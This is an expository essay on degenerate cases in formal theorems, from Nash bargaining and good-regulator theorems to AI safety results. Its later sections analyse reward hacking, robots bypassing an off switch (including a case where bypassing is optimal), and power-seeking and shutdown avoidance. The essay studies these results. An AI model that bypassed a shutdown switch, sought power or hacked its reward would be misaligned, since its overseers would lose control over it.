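In Nash's model of bargaining, two people have to agree on a point in a set S of possible utility pairs. The set is convex, closed and bounded. If they don't agree, they get the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂). Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

where neither person may end up with less than in d. If two people can share 10 units of utility and get nothing without an agreement, the product is greatest when each gets 5.

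The model requires at least one agreement that is strictly better than d for both. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, likewise considers only problems in which mutual benefit is possible. To see why, suppose two different agreements give gains of (a, b) and (a′, b′) with the same product k. The agreement halfway between them is also in S, and its product is

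(a + a′)(b + b′)/4 = (2k + ab′ + a′b)/4

If k is positive, ab′ + a′b is greater than 2k, so the halfway agreement has a product greater than k. Two different agreements therefore can't both be best. This argument fails if k is zero.

Suppose two people are bargaining, and the first can gain anything from 0 to 4 but the second can't gain anything. The product of their gains is zero for every outcome, including the disagreement point d. Nash's formula maximizes this product, so it can't distinguish between no agreement and one that gives the first person 4 and leaves the second no worse off.

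Adding a small possible gain for the second person doesn't settle what the solution should be. Suppose the second person can gain up to a small amount ε regardless of what the first gets. The product of their gains is then greatest when the first person gains 4. If the second person can instead gain at most ε(4 − x), where x is the first person's gain, the product is greatest when x = 2. Both results hold however small ε is. Both sets of agreements shrink to the original one as ε approaches zero, but their solutions approach different points. This resembles the problem of conditioning on an act with probability zero, where too many answers fit.

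The requirement excludes only cases where at least one person can't gain from any agreement that the other would accept. This is because if one agreement benefits the first person without harming the second, and another benefits the second without harming the first, the agreement halfway between them benefits both. The requirement assumes that both people have a reason to bargain, but it is also convenient, because when only one person can gain, we can choose the agreement that is best for that person among those that don't harm the other.

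## Trivial tasks in theorems that agents must model their environment

According to several theorems, an agent can do well only if it contains a model of its environment. A related argument concludes that a capable agent must have a goal. Neither claim can hold for a task at which everything succeeds, because a stone would succeed too. The theorems therefore have to exclude such trivial tasks or allow models that contain no information. Nash's bargaining model similarly excludes people who have nothing to gain from an agreement.

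### A regulator that always does the same thing

A regulator is a device or organism that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claim to show that anyone who builds a regulator has to build a model of the system it regulates.

In Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, the system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds to each state with an action, possibly chosen at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when one outcome is certain.

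The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state, an optimal regulator randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more likely overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In any one state, all the actions it takes must therefore lead to the same outcome.
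2. The regulator can then pick one of these actions for each state and drop the others without changing any outcome. This gives a function from states to actions.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of the system if its action is a function of the system's state, even a constant function. Suppose the system is the weather, the outcome is whether a coat gets wet, and an umbrella always keeps the coat dry. A regulator that always carries the umbrella is optimal, because the outcome is certain. Its function sends both rain and sun to "carry", so it counts as a model of the weather, although it contains no information about the weather. A regulator with only one possible action also has a constant function, and it is optimal because no other regulator is possible.

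Conant and Ashby noticed the empty case. Earlier in the paper, they discuss another definition of regulation, which requires all of the regulator's responses to lead to good outcomes. A regulator with no responses would meet this requirement vacuously. They therefore add a condition to ensure that its rule is a real function and "not, say, the empty set", but they have no condition against constant functions.

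The word "every" in the title is also too strong, because an optimal regulator may still randomise between actions that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". The post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial.

### Remembering a forecast without knowing what it is for

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly. A regulator that just repeated the state as its output could then count as a model. In Wentworth's strengthened version, the regulator has to store information before it knows what decision it will face:

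1. The regulator receives data about the system, such as a weather forecast.
2. It stores some of the information and discards the rest.
3. It receives more data, which determine the decision it faces.
4. It acts on the stored information and the new data.

The information the regulator stores is its model. Wentworth proves that if the regulator acts optimally, stores as little as it can, and might face a sufficiently rich set of decisions, then what it stores is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the first data. The set of decisions is sufficiently rich if, whenever two possible sets of first data imply different probabilities, at least one decision has a different best response under each.

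For example, suppose the forecast gives a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of rain. If the only decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying it is best when the chance of rain is above 30%, the regulator only needs to remember whether the forecast was 10%. If the only decision is what to have for lunch, it needs to remember nothing. But suppose someone might offer it, at any price, a bet that pays $1 if it rains. If the price falls between two forecasts, the regulator should buy the bet after the higher forecast and refuse it after the lower one, so it has to remember the exact probability.

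A regulator with only one option has the same best response to every forecast, so it fails the richness condition if forecasts imply different probabilities. If every forecast implies the same probability, the condition holds vacuously. The theorem is still true in that case, even though the regulator stores nothing, because representing the only possible probability requires no stored information.

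### What a doorstop believes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept trivial models instead of excluding trivial tasks. In their theorem, the agent and its environment each have a set of states. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds and produces a sensor reading, and both move to new states without any randomness. An observer chooses a good set of joint states, for example those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of joint states that meets three conditions:

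- R has at least one member.
- R lies inside the good set.
- If the joint state is in R at one step, it is also in R at the next.

The observer can then say that an agent in state x "believes" the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these attributed beliefs meet three matching conditions. The beliefs must be nonempty for at least one state of the agent, always imply that the goal is met, and change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings.

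The first condition on R is necessary because the empty set is a subset of every good set and no joint state can leave it. Without the condition, every agent would be a good regulator for every goal. The beliefs corresponding to the empty set would be contradictory, like those of the agent that has ruled out every possible world.

Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. The belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in R. This belief never needs updating, because an environment that is in R now will still be in R at the next step. Similarly, a brick is a good regulator of a room that stays at 20 °C by itself. If the good set contains every joint state of agent and environment, every agent is a good regulator and R can contain every state. The belief attributed to the agent is then only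 that the environment is in some state.

By contrast, the beliefs attributed to a detective would change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues don't define a boundary between the two cases, but they don't think we have to take the doorstop's beliefs seriously. Their theorem covers all good regulators, but it doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice to start by building a model. The theorem does fit a current use of the term "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and for a doorstop there are none.

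### When the best decision never changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, transforming it, or doing either with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred. If it makes the best decision after every such change, someone who knows its utility function can work out from its decisions how the variables that affect its utility influence each other, and with what probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they can work this out approximately.

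The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Unmediated task:** the agent's decision doesn't influence any part of the environment that affects its utility.
- **Domain dependence:** there are two probability distributions over the environment that have different optimal policies.

The first assumption mainly simplifies the proof. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on mediated tasks. The second assumption excludes trivial tasks.

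Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 0.7 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 1 in the sun and 0 in the rain. The agent should leave it at home if the probability of sun is above 0.7. To find out what the agent knows about the weather, we tell it that we will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. We then raise q from zero until the agent takes the umbrella. If this happens at q = 0.125, then 0.875 × P(sun) = 0.7, so P(sun) = 0.8.

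If carrying the umbrella were worth 2 in any weather, the agent would carry it for every value of q, and we would learn nothing from its choice. Richens and Everitt prove that domain dependence rules this out, because it implies that no decision is best in every state of the environment. Domain dependence also excludes agents with only one possible decision, since that decision is always the best available.

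Even with both assumptions, the theorem holds only for "almost all" tasks. If we chose the probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. Richens and Everitt illustrate the exceptions with a task whose utility is the agent's decision plus a random number with mean zero. Another variable affects only that number's spread, so it doesn't change expected utility. But the largest decision is always best in this task, so domain dependence already excludes it.

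### Bets that reveal probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They assume that the environment has these properties:

- It has finitely many states and actions.
- The probability of moving from one state to another under a given action doesn't change over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other state.
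- There are at least two actions.

The agent sees the current state and doesn't randomise. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or several sequences joined by "or". For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the same with the rooms in the opposite order. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

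The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that work like bets. To estimate the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, we give the agent a goal with two alternatives, where b is some other action:

- First take action a. Then try a in state s ten times, and reach s′ at most k times.
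- First take action b. Then try a in state s ten times, and reach s′ more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of reaching s′ at most twice in 10 attempts is 38%, and the chance of reaching it at most three times is 65%. An optimal agent therefore starts with b when k is 2 or less and with a when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. More attempts make the estimate more accurate but the goal deeper.

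Every state has to be reachable because the agent must be able to return to s for each attempt. If the agent could never reach s, both alternatives would have probability zero under every policy. Every policy would then be optimal, and we could learn nothing from the first action.

The proof also needs a second action, b. Suppose the weather switches between rain and sun each day with probability p, and all the agent can do is wait. It has only one policy, which is therefore optimal for every goal of any depth. With n = 101 and δ = 0, the theorem would guarantee an estimate within 0.05 of the true value, whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. But the agent waits in both cases, so the estimate would be the same, and no single estimate is within 0.05 of both values. Richens and colleagues exclude this case explicitly, so that the environment "can support non-trivial policies".

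The two actions don't need to have different effects. Even if neither affects the weather, a goal can require the agent to start with one or the other, so the agent can still use them to place different bets. If goals could mention only states, every policy would be equally good in such an environment, and requiring two actions wouldn't be enough.

Richens and colleagues also test a simplified version of the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They limit how many states each action can lead to, so that not every policy reaches a given state. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error falls from 0.066 to 0.031 as the maximum goal depth rises from 10 to 300. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these agents, because they fail completely at some goals.

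### The exception for short-sighted agents

If n is 1, the error formula divides by zero and so guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that this isn't just a weakness of the formula. They define a myopic goal as one that requires the very next state to be in a given set. To be optimal for all such goals, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to each set, not how likely it is to do so.

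The proof uses a degenerate case in which the actions make no difference. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices don't rule out any value of those probabilities.

The exception remains even when actions make a difference. We can change any such environment so that the agent's action determines the next state's probabilities only 1% of the time, and the rest of the time the next state comes from a fixed distribution that ignores the action. The best action for each set stays the same, but we can give any transition almost any probability by choosing the fixed distribution.

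However, the exception depends on what counts as short-sighted. Consider the goal "either take the umbrella now and have rain next, or leave it and have sun next". It concerns only the next step, but each alternative has two parts, so its depth is 2. If the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, an optimal agent's choice shows whether rain or sun is more likely. An agent can therefore reveal something about probabilities without planning beyond the next step, as long as its goals link each outcome to an action.

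### Coin tosses and identical observations

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that can't fully observe their environment. For agents that randomise, δ has to be less than 1/2, because an agent with no knowledge of the environment could toss a coin to decide which side of each bet to take. One side or the other always wins if the agent completes the attempts, so the coin gives it a success probability of 1/2, which is at least half of the best possible probability.

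More surprisingly, the result about observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still concern the real states. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, to decide which alternative is more probable. After that, it can move at random and will eventually complete all the attempts, perhaps without ever learning that it has achieved the goal. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent with only one possible observation could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

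Cifuentes requires the environment to be finite and every state to be reachable, but omits the requirement that the agent have at least two actions. The theorem as stated therefore covers an agent that can only wait, and it is false for that agent. The proof doesn't work in this case because it uses two different actions. Restoring the requirement from the 2025 paper fixes the problem.

### A utility function for every behaviour

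Trivial tasks also cause problems for arguments that capable agents have goals. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices don't maximise any expected utility can end up worse off by its own standards, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Some people conclude from this that advanced AI systems will pursue goals.

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this doesn't follow, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. There are two simple ways to find one:

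- **Constant utility:** give every outcome the same value. Every policy is then optimal.
- **Tailored utility:** give a history the value 1 if the agent acts in it exactly as it is disposed to act, and 0 otherwise.

For example, an agent that carries an umbrella only on Mondays, whatever the weather, maximises both functions. Savage's P5 excludes the first function because P5 requires the agent to prefer some consequence to another. The second function satisfies P5 and even makes the agent's behaviour the only optimal one. We could exclude it by requiring utility to depend on outcomes and not on actions, but this works only if the outcomes don't record what the agent did. The outcomes in the original umbrella matrix do record this, so for each option, some utility function on the worlds makes that option the only best one.

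Richens and colleagues make a similar point about theorems like Savage's. We may be able to assign a utility function and a world model to an agent that acts at random, but this doesn't show that the agent needed a world model. They avoid the problem in their own theorem by giving the agent its goals in advance and comparing its success with what is possible in the real environment.

One reply to Shah is that coherence arguments are about agents that already care about particular things, such as money. If we know that an agent wants money, we can't explain a series of losing trades by saying that it likes making them. Katja Grace argued in 2021 that coherence arguments also describe a pressure for change, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. These replies give the arguments some content by assuming that the agent has preferences about outcomes.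 An agent with a constant utility function loses no utility in any trade, so it is under no such pressure.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much a utility function helps us predict what an agent does, rather than whether some utility function fits the agent. For each level of expected utility, we find the most random policy that achieves that level, and from these policies we choose the one that best predicts the agent. The score is how much better this policy predicts the agent than a uniformly random one does.

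For a single decision, these policies choose option a with probability proportional to e^(β × EU(a)), where β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. The table gives the scores of some umbrella agents in bits. Each score is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the agent's choice, minus the same average for the random policy.

| Options | Utility | Agent's behaviour | Best predicted probability of carrying | Score |
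|---|---|---|---|---|
| **carry or leave** | 1 for carrying, 0 for leaving | always carries | 1 | 1 |
| **carry or leave** | 1 for carrying, 0 for leaving | carries 3/4 of the time | 3/4 | 0.19 |
| **carry or leave** | the same for both | always carries | 1/2 | 0 |
| **carry only** | any | always carries | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent's choice doesn't affect its utility. No value of β makes either option more likely, so the utility function doesn't help predict the choice. In the last row, the utility function predicts the choice perfectly, but so does the random policy, because there is only one option. The measure is therefore zero in both cases without a special exception.

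It doesn't solve the problem of tailored utility functions. If we allow them, any agent that doesn't randomise gets the highest possible score, including the one that carries its umbrella only on Mondays. The score is informative only if we first restrict which utility functions count as possible goals.

### Optimisers that can't achieve anything

An agent may also be trying to achieve something in an environment where it can't succeed. Suppose a program controls a robot arm and works out whether to pick up an umbrella to keep a coat dry, but someone has cut the wire to the arm. The program still compares its options and chooses the better one, but its choices no longer affect whether the coat gets wet. Its goal-directedness towards a dry coat is therefore zero, the same as a stone's.

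Cutting the wire is only one way to make an agent fail. Its sensors may not detect anything relevant to its goal, or its environment may be too complicated for any hypothesis it can represent. It may also face an opponent that predicts what it wants and prevents it, as Death does in the Death in Damascus problem.

Definitions based on success don't distinguish such an agent from a stone. If a goal is impossible, the definition of Richens and colleagues counts every policy as optimal, so both the agent and the stone pass. If the environment always leaves the good set, both fail under the definition of Virgo and colleagues. In both cases, the environment determines the result, regardless of what is inside the agent.

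We could instead define agents by their internal structure, for example by whether they contain a process that compares options and selects the best. The disconnected program would then still be an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate world model but plan badly, so that their method fails to recover the model from its behaviour. Examining the agent's internal activations may still reveal the model.

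Another approach is to still judge agents by their behaviour, but in more than one environment. If we repair the wire, the program picks up the umbrella when rain is likely, and the stone still does nothing.

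## Constant rewards, certain beliefs and idle systems in safety definitions

If a definition of safety only forbids behaviour such as resisting shutdown, gathering resources or exploiting loopholes in instructions, then a stone is safe, and so is a program disconnected from its robot arm. Similar cases arise in formal theories of reward hacking, off switches, power-seeking and industrial control when a reward is constant, a belief is certain or a system can't do anything. The theorems usually exclude these cases with an extra condition. Without that condition, the theorems are false, or true only in a sense that offers no protection.

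### Paying a robot for fewer and fewer rooms

Designers who train an agent with rewards often can't write down exactly what they want, so they use a simpler proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving the proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The pair is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

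J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is unhackable. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. The table shows what happens as the proxy reward covers fewer rooms, first for a robot that always makes a definite choice and then for one that can also randomise.

| The proxy pays 1 for | Hackable with 8 definite policies? | Hackable with randomisation? |
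|---|---|---|
| **all three rooms** | no | no |
| **attic and bedroom** | no | yes |
| **attic only** | yes | yes |
| **nothing** | no | no |

If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two deterministic policies in the strictly opposite order to the true reward. With randomised policies, it can. Cleaning the attic with probability 1/2 earns 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

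The last row is the degenerate case, in which the proxy always gives zero reward. It never ranks one policy strictly above another, so it can't reverse any of the true reward's rankings. No change raises the proxy, so it is vacuously true that every change that does so leaves the true reward no lower. But the robot may still clean nothing, since all policies score the same under the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable doesn't tell us whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. The same is true of knowing that a pair is unhackable.

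Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if all the policies in the set have the same value under it, and call two reward functions equivalent if they rank those policies in the same order. Their main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and nontrivial on it are equivalent. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains all policies with slightly different action probabilities.

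The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. In the space of these visit counts, the policies with the same value as a given policy form a plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If the planes for two reward functions tilt differently, some nearby policy is better under one and worse under the other, and the pair is hackable, so the planes of an unhackable pair must coincide. A constant reward has no such plane, because all policies have the same value under it. The theorem needs a separate clause for this case because a constant proxy and a varying true reward are unhackable without being equivalent.

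The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, stating that two reward functions "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". Taken literally, this would make every non-constant reward function hackable relative to itself. The theorem also has a small gap, because it doesn't require the open set to be nonempty. The empty set is open and lies inside every set of policies, so without this condition the theorem would apply to the robot's eight definite policies, where the proxy for two rooms is a counterexample. The proof does assume the condition, since it starts by choosing a policy from the open set.

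Considering only policies that score within ε of the best doesn't avoid the theorem for any positive ε, because the set of such policies still contains a nonempty open set. If ε is zero and we score policies by the proxy, only the proxy's optimal policies remain. The proxy is constant on those, so the pair is unhackable in the same empty sense as in the last row of the table.

### A finite set with only two policies

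Skalse and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies have different visit counts, then for any reward function R₁ there is a nontrivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. To find R₂, they gradually change R₁ into its negative while avoiding constant rewards. They stop when a strict preference first becomes a tie, before any preference reverses.

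The theorem is false for a set of exactly two policies. Suppose R₁ prefers π to π′. A nontrivial R₂ must also prefer one of them, because only the constant reward values the two equally. If R₂ prefers π, it is equivalent to R₁, and if it prefers π′, the pair is hackable.

The proof wrongly claims that the path can avoid constant rewards. It assumes that a reward must meet two independent equations to be constant on two policies, but there is only one, J(π) = J(π′). The solutions form a plane that separates R₁ from its negative, so every path between the two rewards crosses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found the error and proved that the theorem fails in this way whenever all the visit counts lie on one line. The corrected theorem excludes that case, which the paper describes as degenerate and easy to rule out.

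Sets of two policies occur in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set containing only the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. This rules out an optimal policy that beats the reference under the proxy but does worse under the true reward, though the result does not cover other policies. The paper also discusses a newer definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward. This implicitly excludes constant proxies, because the formula for correlation divides by the proxy's standard deviation, which is zero when the proxy is constant.

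*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from rewards to an agent's model of its environment. A model is exploitable if one policy has a strictly higher value than another under the model but a strictly lower value in the real environment. The paper finds that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that even finite sets don't guarantee an interesting exception. But if the agent cares only about its immediate reward, all models give the same values, so none is exploitable, however wrong it is. This is the right result, because such an agent never uses the model's predictions.

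### A robot that is certain it is right

In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot wants to maximise a human's utility but may not know what that is. It is considering an action worth u to the human, where u may be negative. The robot has three options:

- **Act**, bypassing the off switch. This is worth u.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Wait** and let the human decide whether to allow the action or press the off switch.

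The human knows u. A rational human allows the action if u is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting is worth max(u, 0). The robot doesn't know u and has to use its expected value, written E. Waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[u], 0). The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This is never negative, because the human can choose separately for each value of u, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them.

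| The robot's belief about u | Waiting | Best alternative | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+1 or −1, with even odds** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **+1 with probability 0.9, otherwise −1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **+1 or +3, with even odds** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **certainly +1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **certainly −1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative. The third row shows why the condition includes both signs. That robot is uncertain about u but sure that the action is good, so it can't learn anything useful from the human's decision.

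A robot with an incentive of zero is indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it working, so a small change can decide which it does. If the human makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, for example, a robot that is certain u is +1 gets 0.99 from waiting and 1 from acting, so it bypasses the switch. If it instead gives even odds to +1 and −1, waiting is still worth 0.49, well above the alternatives.

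Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that for a robot that is certain of u, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. This fails when the robot is certain that u is exactly 0, because all three options are then worth 0 whatever the human does. Waiting is therefore optimal even with a human who always presses the switch and so breaks their rule for a rational human.

The human's choice can also give the robot no information about u. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on u, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of the other two options, so waiting is never better than both. If that probability is 1, waiting has the same result as acting, and a robot that always waits looks obedient even though the human never uses the switch.

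A designer can make the robot certain by mistake, for example by leaving out of its prior every hypothesis on which the action is harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the prior being free of critical errors, and recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system. The theorem's condition concerns what the robot believes, so checking it requires knowledge of the robot's prior, but a last-resort button is supposed to work without that knowledge.

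### When the human doesn't know everything either

Later work drops the assumption that the human knows u. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of an operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

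| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **System version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **System version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. But if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average is 1.75. So even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human may do best to bypass the switch.

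Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, then in some optimal pair of policies the AI always waits, and if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, then in some optimal pair the AI never waits. An observation with only one possible value adds no information, so if neither side observes anything, both results apply. They are consistent because more than one pair can be optimal. We therefore can't infer from the optimality of always waiting that the AI has any reason to wait.

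*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the game to many rounds, so that an agent can gradually accumulate information or escape control. The original game is the special case with one round.

### How much power a switched-off agent has

A common argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown is that they can achieve more while they are running. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into theorems about agents in environments with finitely many states. Each state has a reward, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1. They measure the agent's power in state s by how well it could do on average over many possible reward functions:

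POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s, and V(s) is the total reward the agent gets from s onwards if it acts optimally. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The first factor turns the remaining total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever and receives the same reward r at every step, so V is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average of r is 1/2, so an agent that can no longer do anything has a POWER of 1/2, not 0.

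The same is true wherever the agent has only one possible future, even if it passes through many states. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that knows nothing about its environment and so acts at random whatever its goal. With rewards of this kind, it also scores 1/2, no matter how many actions it has. A score of 1/2 therefore means "no better than chance", and only differences in score between states indicate how much control an agent has.

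Even this reading fails if we know the agent's reward function. If that function gives a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER, although the agent can't do anything there.

The definition of power-seeking also has a degenerate case. One action "seeks more POWER" than another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average. Because this inequality is weak, the only action available in a state seeks more POWER than itself, and two actions with the same effect each seek more POWER than the other.

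### Why the theorem needs a third final state

To show that agents "tend" to avoid shutdown, Turner and colleagues rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. One outcome tends to be optimal compared with another if at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second. A constant reward function has only one arrangement, which favours neither outcome, so the condition holds for every pair of outcomes, with zero rearrangements on each side.

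One of their results concerns agents that care only about long-run average reward. Suppose such an agent is one step away from several final states, which it can't leave. One of these is shutdown, and the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Final states, including shutdown | POWER before choosing | Chance that shutdown isn't the best |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
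| **3** | 3/4 | 2/3 |

If shutdown is the only final state, the set of alternatives is empty, so the agent can't tend to end up in one. The result therefore assumes a second final state. With only two final states, the tendency holds in both directions, because swapping their rewards turns every case that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. Turner and colleagues need a third final state to prove that the opposite tendency doesn't also hold.

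The other results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" have the same structure. If one state offers a copy of all the options in another, it tends to have at least as much POWER. The reverse is false if the set of additional options is nonempty after removing those that are never uniquely the best. This condition excludes agents whose options are all equivalent. Without it, "this agent tends to seek power" could be true of an agent whose choices never affect its power.

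These counts depend on how the model represents shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there. For example, with eight idle states and two others, a patient agent with random rewards prefers an idle state 80% of the time.

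If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, Thorstad argues, we could prevent AI systems from seeking power by telling them about Dreamland. If sophisticated agents would instead treat all the idle states as alike, we can't conclude much from a model representing shutdown by one state. Treating the idle states as alike amounts to deleting duplicates, as in Cartesian frames. If the eight idle states always have the same reward, they count as one final state out of three, and the agent prefers them only a third of the time.

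Later work weakens the original assumptions and sometimes the conclusions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision trees with final outcomes instead of endless sequences of rewards. It proves that if most goals favour a notion of power, that notion can't rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, therefore, the tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

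### A factory that never starts

Engineers met the problem of the idle system long before AI safety researchers did. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for systems such as production lines. They describe the system, called the plant, by sequences of events. After each sequence, a supervisor may disable controllable events that could come next, such as an operator switching a machine on, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a running machine breaking.

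The designer specifies a target behaviour K, which is a set of sequences the plant can produce. K is controllable if, whenever a sequence is in K and the plant can continue it with an uncontrollable event, the longer sequence is also in K. Suppose K contains every initial part of its sequences. Then, by the basic existence theorem, some supervisor makes the plant produce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and nonempty.

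The empty set ∅ is vacuously controllable, because it contains no sequence that an uncontrollable event could continue. But no supervisor can produce it, because every supervised behaviour contains at least the empty sequence ε, which the plant has produced before any event occurs. A plant that never does anything has the behaviour {ε}. The difference between {ε} and ∅ is like the difference between an agent whose only policy is the empty function and an agent with no policies.

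Some statements of the theorem omit the condition that K be nonempty. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) defines every supervised behaviour to include ε, so its existence theorem, which omits the condition, fails for K = ∅. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) states one existence theorem without the condition and another with it.

Excluding the empty set from the definition of "controllable" would be a worse repair. If a target isn't controllable, engineers look for the largest controllable part of it. This part always exists because any union of controllable sets is controllable and every target contains the empty set, which counts as controllable. Suppose a machine must never break. If it starts switched off, the supervisor can keep it off, and the largest controllable part is {ε}. If it is already running, it may break before the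 supervisor can do anything, and the largest controllable part is ∅. The empty set is useful here because it shows that no supervisor can meet the requirement.

The supervisor in the first case meets the requirement by disabling everything it can. This works for every pure safety requirement, meaning one that only forbids certain sequences, as long as some supervisor can meet it. The only sequences left are those that consist entirely of uncontrollable events, and no supervisor can remove those, so the resulting behaviour is the smallest possible.

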